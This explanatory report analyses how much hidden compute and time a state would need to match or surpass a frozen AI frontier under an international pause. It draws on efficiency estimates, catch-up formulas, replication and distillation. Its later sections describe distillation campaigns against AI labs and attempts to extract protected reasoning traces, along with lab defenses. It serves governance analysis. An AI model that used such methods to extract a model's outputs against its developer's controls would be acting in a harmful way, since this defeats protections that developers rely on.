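# Matching or Passing a Frozen AI Frontier with Hidden Compute

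## What a pause freezes, and the two aims of a secret program

A pause on frontier AI is an agreement under which governments stop companies and state laboratories from training more powerful AI models, either for a set term or until some condition holds. "Frontier" means the most capable models that exist at a given time. Some people in the industry support a milder version. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

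A state could sign an agreement to pause AI development, halt its visible projects and continue in secret. How much hardware a secret program would need, and for how long, depends on what the state is trying to build and on what exactly the pause freezes.

### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second.

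Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute yields. It improves with better model designs, training procedures and data. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Effective compute is T × A, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in some base year.

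Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, so its effective compute is also 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers then find methods that triple efficiency. The developer can now train an equally capable model with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Or it can use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP again and reach an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to train the same model.

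*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same multiplication to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models about four years apart. Training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold, to an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency tripled each year, which contributed another factor of about 80 over the four years. Effective compute therefore grew some 800,000-fold, or closer to ten million-fold counting the improvements that developers make after the main training run. Excluding those improvements, about two thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from bigger runs and one third from better methods.

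Capability rises with effective compute partly because more compute lets developers train larger models on larger datasets, and those models have performed better across a wide range of tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Empirically, equal gains in capability require equal multiples of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a figure from Epoch AI's data equivalent to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The formula gives the same gain whether the increase comes from chips or from methods.

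That last part is a shaky assumption here. It holds only if algorithmic progress is "scale-free", meaning that a new method helps a small training run by the same factor as a giant one. If some methods help only in giant runs, a program with little hardware gains less from them than the headline efficiency figure would imply. Training compute is also an incomplete measure of capability, since developers can get better answers from the same parameters by using more compute when they run the model, letting it work longer on a problem.

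### Forms a pause could take

The simplest form of pause is a cap on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), drafted for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes one. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Further training of models that predate the agreement would have to stay below 10²³. States would also restrict research into better training methods. Existing models would remain in use, so the legal frontier would stay at or near the level of the best model from before the agreement.

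Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a blunter measure, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) presents the pause as a fallback in case legal liability does not restrain AI development enough. The term "d/acc" is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, his program of favoring technologies that protect people over technologies that threaten them. During the pause, industrial AI chips would keep running only if they received new signatures each week from three international bodies, and consumer hardware would be exempt. The scheme does not cap capability, so anyone could still train a better model on the remaining 1 to 10 percent of compute, and the frontier could still advance, though presumably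 very slowly.

A ceiling can also rise by agreement. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that companies keep training in data centers that both countries monitor, under a capability ceiling that the two raise at the same time and the same rate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, dates the deal to 2029, a full pause to 2035 and a restart to 2040, so the frontier rises for several years and then stays fixed for five. The pause begins at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the best human experts in every field.

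How far the frontier can advance under a cap depends on the cap's details. Under MIRI's draft, owners of the best existing model could still train it with up to 10²³ more FLOP and improve its results through better prompting. New models could also catch up. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the compute the draft allows for a new model, so a developer who wanted to match it lawfully would need methods about 21 times as efficient. Efficiency gains on that scale are quite possible, and if they continued under an unchanged cap, lawfully trained models would eventually surpass the frozen one. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues restrict research in their draft. They also let the head of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the coalition's council must approve the change.

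The draft also limits hardware clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running nonstop would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. A covert program here therefore means one with much more hardware than that.

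None of these arrangements can easily lower the frontier, because the models that exist at the start of a pause will continue to exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but as Barnett points out, a cluster of only a few can then run it. The finished parameters are a file that anyone with access can copy (those of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte), and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

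A pause does not have to stop chip production either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a pause as extra time at one capability level while compute keeps growing, so a laboratory that resumes has more hardware than when it stopped. Gan does the same in a model of two rival powers and assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. That rate is a guess about a world under treaty, and MIRI's draft would send every new chip to monitored facilities. Still, it seems right that under a cap or a ceiling, capability would stop advancing while the hardware for advancing it accumulates. Buterin's version is the exception while it lasts, because chips without signatures cannot run at all, whether for training or for ordinary use.

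### Catching up and surpassing

The frozen frontier is the best model that anyone lawfully trained before the pause. A covert program might aim either to catch up, by producing an equally capable model, or to surpass the frontier, by producing a more capable one.

In the notation above, T* is the training compute of the frozen model, and A is the covert program's efficiency relative to the methods behind that model. Catching up takes T*/A of compute, and surpassing the frozen model by a factor of m in effective compute takes m × T*/A. With the earlier figures, a frozen model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a tripling of efficiency, catching up takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and training a model with ten times the effective compute takes 10²⁶. The covert program's efficiency may lag well behind the best in the world, and no one knows in advance how large m has to be before the extra capability matters.

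*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in two ways that correspond fairly well to the two aims. One looks for later models that reach an earlier model's capability with less compute, which indicates how much less compute a program would need to catch up. The other holds the compute budget fixed and measures how much capability rises from year to year, which indicates how much a program of constant size might improve if it aims to go further.

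A country whose own laboratory trained the frozen model already has the parameters, so a covert program there starts level with the frontier and its only aim would be to surpass it. A country that is behind has to catch up first. The gap between the two leading powers may be small. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might draw level in around six months. Under Plan A, people all over the world could use the frontier models without possessing them, because the models themselves would stay inside guarded data centers.

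### Three bars

Success at either aim is measured against the frozen model. How useful that success would be to the state behind the program and how dangerous it would be to everyone else are separate questions, and the three standards are easy to confuse.

The parity bar is the capability of the last lawful model. It stays fixed under a cap with effective research controls but rises until 2035 under Plan A. Parity can be worth pursuing even when everybody can use the lawful model, because lawful use comes with conditions. In Alexander's account of Plan A, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the top models do and report anything suspicious to human monitors, whereas an equally capable secret model would run unmonitored.

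Leading is harder than reaching parity, because a program needs a better model than any its rivals may run. While the frontier is frozen and still in use, any improvement on the frozen model is enough. If the agreed ceiling rises, a program that leads this year can trail after the next increase. A program could also lead with a model weaker than the best ever trained. Barnett argues that if someone had built a catastrophically dangerous model before the pause, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Law-abiding states might then be running something weaker. Under Buterin's soft pause, rivals keep their best model but lose most of the chips they would run it on. In every case, a lead over permitted models lasts only as long as rivals comply, since they can start training again once they discover the program.

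The absolute bar is the level at which a model is dangerous or decisive in itself, regardless of what rivals are running. Under Barnett's broad definition, a model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop a system that does, or could be modified to do either. A model that can automate AI research therefore qualifies even if it could do no great harm by itself. It is harder to say what level of capability would be decisive. Gan considers a case in which a secret advance by the leading country becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress. That threshold is an assumption, and it measures distance from the frozen frontier, so the capability it implies depends on when the pause begins.

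The proposals differ sharply in where they freeze the frontier relative to the absolute bar. MIRI's draft aims to stop development before any AI can automate AI research, so a covert program that only caught up would still be short of danger, if the drafters have judged the level correctly. Plan A stops at TED-AI, a system that outperforms the best human experts in every field, including AI research. By Barnett's definition, such a system is already catastrophically dangerous. A covert program that caught up with that frontier would therefore clear both the parity bar and the absolute bar, at least as far as danger goes, with the same model.

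A pause could help a covert program catch up, because the frontier would stop advancing while the compute needed to reach it might keep falling each year. But the program might also lose a source of new methods, since it could otherwise learn from what the leaders publish and sell, and surpassing the frontier might still take hardware on the scale of the largest lawful projects. Judging whether a pause makes the program's task easier requires separate estimates of the compute and time needed to catch up and to surpass, and a clear statement of which of the three bars the program is trying to clear.

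## Why a fixed capability needs less compute each year

A covert program needs T*/A of compute to match the frozen model. T* is fixed once the pause begins, but A keeps growing as long as people keep improving training methods and the program can get the results. The speed at which the compute requirement falls is probably the most important factor in catching up, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of twenty.

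### The catch-up formula

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor a each year. After t years, a model as capable as the frozen one takes T*/aᵗ of compute to train. A program that can spend a fraction f of the original training compute on a single run has f × T* available, so it draws level when

T*/aᵗ = f × T*

T* cancels, and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln(1/f) / ln(a)

The wait depends on the logarithm of the program's compute as a share of the frozen model's, and not on the frozen model's absolute size. A program with a hundredth of the compute waits twice as long as one with a tenth. If the countries trying to hold such a program back seize nine tenths of its chips, they add ln(10)/ln(a) years to its wait, however many chips it had to begin with.

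The table gives the wait for three values of a that span most published estimates. It also gives the compute still required after pauses of two, five and ten years, as a fraction of T*.

| Yearly gain a | Wait if f = 1/10 | Wait if f = 1/100 | Required after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1/9 | 1/243 | 1/59,000 |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 1/100 | 1/100,000 | 1/10 billion |
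| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1/3,600 | 1/780 million | 1/(6 × 10¹⁷) |

A program whose methods trail the best in the world by a year has to add that year to each wait.

The last two columns need a sanity check. Take a frozen model that its developer trained on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum throughput, the training took about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a = 10, ten years of progress would shrink the job to a minute and a half on one H100. With a = 60, it would take about a millionth of a second, which is absurd. Even with a = 3, a single chip would need less than six months. Efficiency gains presumably stop somewhere before that, though nobody knows where. The faster rates also rest on only about two and a half years of data, so the formula seems usable for waits of roughly that length and speculative for a pause of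 a decade.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

In an early measurement of this kind, from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source models in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had come to take 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 per year. Epoch AI also warns that the result depends on the chosen target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

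For language models, the standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 3-fold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of models built between 2012 and 2023. The study covers pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It measures performance by loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Ho and colleagues modeled loss as a fixed minimum plus two penalties, one for too few parameters and one for too little data, and allowed each parameter and each piece of data to count for more in later years. With later data, the 95 percent interval for the estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

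Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's draft agreement, estimated the rate more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, for models dating from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slopes show how fast the compute needed fell, and range from about 2-fold a year at one threshold to 30,000-fold at another. Their median is 16, and their mean, weighted by Scher's confidence in each threshold, is just under 60. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier work, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

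That spread casts doubt on the method. The 30,000-fold slope begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band but used much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Training had not become many times more efficient in that week. In the comments under the post, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the numbers without them. The median stayed at 16, the mean fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. For the following year, the critic expected a fall of about 13-fold, not very far from the 20-fold fall Scher expected.

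As a check, Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

Ho has since raised the 2024 figure. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is that the total training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That total includes post-training, the phases after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a model that reasons at length. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, of which he is also first author, arrived at 6-, 10- or 20-fold depending on the method.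 A simpler comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, implies only 2- to 5-fold a year. The two models used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a general knowledge test. Ho's statistical work also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate wrong by as much as a factor of nine.

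The estimates above all use models that companies happened to build, but Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so it seems fair to multiply them, which gives a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

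That is well below the other recent figures, partly because Patel and Han did no post-training and used only public methods, and their largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than the frozen model in the example above. They also suspect that the recipes' main contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing the failures that stop them. That benefit would hardly show up in a test on small models.

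### What each estimate holds fixed

An estimate that holds loss fixed counts only what pretraining achieves. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A covert program trying to match GPT-5.2 would need those gains, but an estimate like the 3-fold one from 2024 leaves them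 out.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the same data by the evaluation group METR, found that loss (also called log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The analysis plots loss against release date and does not hold training compute fixed, so the faster fall could come from bigger training runs as well as better methods, and it does not establish that *a* has jumped too. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that both contributed substantially. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research along with more compute. That is guesswork about one company, but it is hard to rule out without knowing the compute behind each model.

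*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of using a finished model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. This cost can fall even while training compute rises, because developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient to make it cheap to run. Patel and Han put this overtraining at up to 100-fold for frontier models.

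Prices also depend on chip costs and on how hard companies compete. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they restricted the data to open models, to control for competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This gave about 3-fold a year.

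*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that figure of 3 with the 3 from 2024 and a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similarity between these figures means less than it seems to, because one describes pretraining compute at a fixed loss and another describes prices at a fixed score.

| Estimate | Held fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
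| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | Pretraining compute | 3 |
| Scher | Benchmark score | Training compute, mostly pretraining | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | Capability | All training compute | 10 |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark score | Pretraining compute, small runs | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Price of use, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3 |
| Roodman | Benchmark score | Price of use | 13 |
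| Cotra and colleagues | Neither compute nor capability | Loss | Not comparable |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to a program that wants to match the frozen model's capabilities, but several things probably inflate them. Developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models get some of their score from compute at the time of use. Scher's method also selects the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each capability level, so a single underestimate can set the trend. Both figures include models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which a covert program may or may not have access to. A factor of about 10 per year seems a fair central guess, and 3 is still quite possible. Either rate would describe an industry running at full speed, which a pause might change.

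### Gains that appear only in large runs

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it rose about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. That seems odd, because the two models' designs are not that different. Ho's Epoch AI essay offers two explanations: better data, and methods whose benefits depend on scale.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the best example of a scale-dependent method, one that saves proportionally more compute in larger runs. In experiments that Ho cites from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP implies a saving of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer itself and a better balance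 between parameters and data. The exact number is unreliable because the extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three methods that work at any size together reduced compute by a factor of 3.5 in a small model, while methods that need scale have reduced it 10- to 50-fold or more in large ones.

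With a tenth of the compute in the earlier example, a covert run would still use 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 took, and most scale-dependent methods should work at that scale. With a ten-thousandth, some of these methods would help little or even hurt. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a design might reduce the compute needed by 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. Catch-up estimates like Scher's already include some of this effect because they are based on what smaller runs achieved. Still, the formula is more reliable at f = 1/10 than at f = 1/10,000.

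### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The best-known case of catching up with less compute is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It was roughly as capable as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July after a final training run of 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Josephson recounts that DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a less powerful version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. If we assume 40 percent utilization and ignore the difference between the chips, Llama's run used about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and DeepSeek's about 4 × 10²⁴, so f was about 1/11.

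With a = 10, the formula predicts a wait of a little over a year for that share, and with a = 60 about seven months, but the actual wait was five months. If the whole gap came from progress during those five months, the yearly gain would be more than 300-fold, which is implausible. Most of the gap must have existed when Llama came out, so the comparison reflects the difference between the two developers as much as five months of progress. Meta had used a fairly conventional design and a lot of compute, while DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word, as well as a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic.

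The critic of Scher's post distinguished catching up with a developer that made up for weak methods with compute, as people widely believe Meta and xAI did, from catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A frozen frontier model would more likely come from the second group, which would leave less inefficiency to exploit at the start. DeepSeek-V3 does show that a developer short of good chips can match a leading open model within months, using about a tenth of the compute. This supports the formula's direction but doesn't determine the value of a. The hours also cover only the final run and leave out the experiments that led up to it, which a covert program would also have to run unless others had already published the results.

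### Time in place of chips

If the frontier is frozen, a program can also make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilization and the time they run. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s supply about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A cluster of 10,000 supplies about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than a third as much, and reaches the same total in about two years and nine months.

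Starting at once is not the fastest plan, however, because a long run largely commits the program to the methods of the day it began. Let R be the compute that the cluster supplies in a year. If the program first waits s years, the run takes T*/(R × aˢ) years, and the whole project takes

s + T*/(R × aˢ)

Starting a day later means finishing earlier as long as the delay shortens the run by more than a day. The delay and the time saved are equal when the run lasts 1/ln(a) years, which is about eleven months for a = 3, five months for a = 10 and three months for a = 60. The table applies this to the frozen model of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives the total time, including the wait.

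| Cluster | Start at once | Best timing, a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 27 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 H100s | 1,700 years | 7.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |

If methods did not improve, cutting the chips to a tenth would make the wait ten times as long, but with progress each such cut adds about two years to the wait at a = 3 and one year at a = 10. The bottom row is the limit for unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft. It is also the least reliable row, because a run that small would miss many of the gains that depend on scale. Still, Barnett argues that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if methods kept improving without limit, for example once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Before then, governments would have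 to lower the permitted training compute repeatedly.

Waiting helps a covert program much less when the frontier is moving. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis of the longest sensible training run applied the same tradeoff to the open race, where chips improve along with methods. It concluded that developers should not let a run last more than about 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. A small program would fall behind even with shorter runs. Better methods help the leader too, so at best they cancel out, and the leader's clusters keep growing. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute rose about tenfold a year. At that pace, a program with a constant stock of chips and methods as good as the leader's would fall from a tenth of the leader's effective compute to a hundredth in one year. Plan A's rising ceiling is between a frozen frontier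 and an open race. Until 2035, waiting would help a covert program only if its methods improved faster than the two governments raised the limit.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

If the program's total computing power grew by a factor h each year instead of staying constant, the wait would shrink to ln(1/f)/ln(a × h) years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If the comparison is between exponential rates, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of about 1.5 each year. A program that spent the same amount on chips every year, and replaced all its chips each time, would then have h = 1.5. With a = 3 and a tenth of the frozen model's compute, it would catch up in 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

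A pause may well take away the help from cheaper hardware, because a program cut off from new chips, as MIRI's draft intends, gains nothing when prices fall. Better methods are much harder to withhold, because a program can learn them from a paper or a newly hired researcher. For such a program h is 1, and the formula should not use the 13-fold fall in the price of use, since part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. Only better methods (a) shorten the wait, and the chips the program held when the pause began limit how large f can be.

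## Copying methods that lead to the frontier and stop there

The catch-up formula assumes that methods improve each year, but a program that is behind does not have to invent the improvements itself, because someone has already built the model it wants to match. The pioneer had to run the failed experiments as well as the successful ones, without knowing whether the goal was reachable. A follower can skip many of those experiments, and in some cases it can avoid training altogether.

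### Three routes for a developer short of compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is about how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Many Chinese companies are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such a company can improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. Epoch AI argues that the company can pass the leaders only with better algorithms and data of its own, since reproducing a result yields at best the same result.

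Small developers have some reason to try risky methods, since a failure costs them less than it would cost a company with giant training runs. But testing whether a method scales takes a lot of compute, the leaders pay researchers more, and some methods save proportionally more compute in bigger runs. Large transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Barnett points out that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government running a covert program might also struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing.

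Epoch AI asks whether copying can close the gap to a leader who keeps improving and can use the same methods. That is a high standard, and replication and distillation are more useful against a frozen frontier.

### Knowledge and published methods

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others put effort into reproducing it, knowing that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much.

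This kind of knowledge mainly reduces the experiments a follower has to run. T* excludes experiments, although AI companies spend most of their compute on them. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip many of the failures, but not all, because details matter and companies rarely publish what went wrong. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from others.

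A fully published method saves more compute, since it raises A and also reduces the compute needed for the final run. That saving ends when the program's methods are as good as the best published ones. If researchers elsewhere keep publishing during the pause, their new methods could take the program past the frozen model, but those methods would have been discovered after the freeze.

Epoch AI notes that in an open race, even a follower that learned the leader's methods instantly would fall further behind during the roughly three months a new training run might take. Ordinarily, leaders also learn from their followers, particularly those that publish their models. A covert program publishes nothing, so knowledge would flow only from the leaders to the program.

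### Distillation

Distillation means training a less capable model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The student learns from finished solutions that may have taken the teacher's developer much trial and error to obtain.

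Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The gap between the two tests suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

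In the catch-up formula, a threefold saving would shorten the wait by ln(3)/ln(a) years, which is about six months at a = 10 and a year at a = 3. The estimates of a include distilled models, so they probably already include some of that saving.

A student also needs enough capacity. The table gives scores for R1 and some of its students. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text.

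| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation may mostly make a student more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model taught three smaller models from the same family, with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Each student wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher scored every word. When the models answered directly, the students reached 92, 74 and 55 percent of the teacher's accuracy, from largest to smallest. In the main version of the experiment, where the models reasoned at length before answering, the students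 reached 76, 46 and 34 percent.

The students' own starting ability also limited how well they did after distillation. In all 27 comparisons, a student's accuracy on a single attempt after distillation was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts beforehand. Problems it had never solved contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. Because these students were so small, it is far from certain that large models behave the same way. If they do, distillation replaces a good deal of post-training but not much pretraining, and a covert program would still need a strong base model.

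Skill on hard tasks seems to transfer less well than skill on easy ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. The Llama model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH test it reached only 12 to 16 percent, and training on questions and answers without worked solutions was enough to reach 11 percent.

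A stronger teacher does not necessarily help. On the reasoning tasks where distillation did little, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found no consistent advantage from a more capable teacher. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In the simple linear classifiers it analyzes, a student can learn from its teacher only what the training data reveal and the student can represent.

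### Reports of distillation from the laboratories

Some developers evidently think large-scale distillation is worthwhile. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By October, Anthropic's count was at least 44.8 million exchanges by four Chinese companies, according to the think tank SCSP's report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. These are allegations by an interested party, and the number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of how much a developer gained from them. DeepSeek accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, but its R1 model brought China closer to the US frontier than at any other point in SCSP's chart.

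The NSA, CISA and FBI concluded in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs. How much of China's progress distillation explains is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure this, and SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese companies' own engineering.

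A leader can make distillation harder. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defenses have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI protects its models' exact reasoning, which is especially useful to a student model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which students trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

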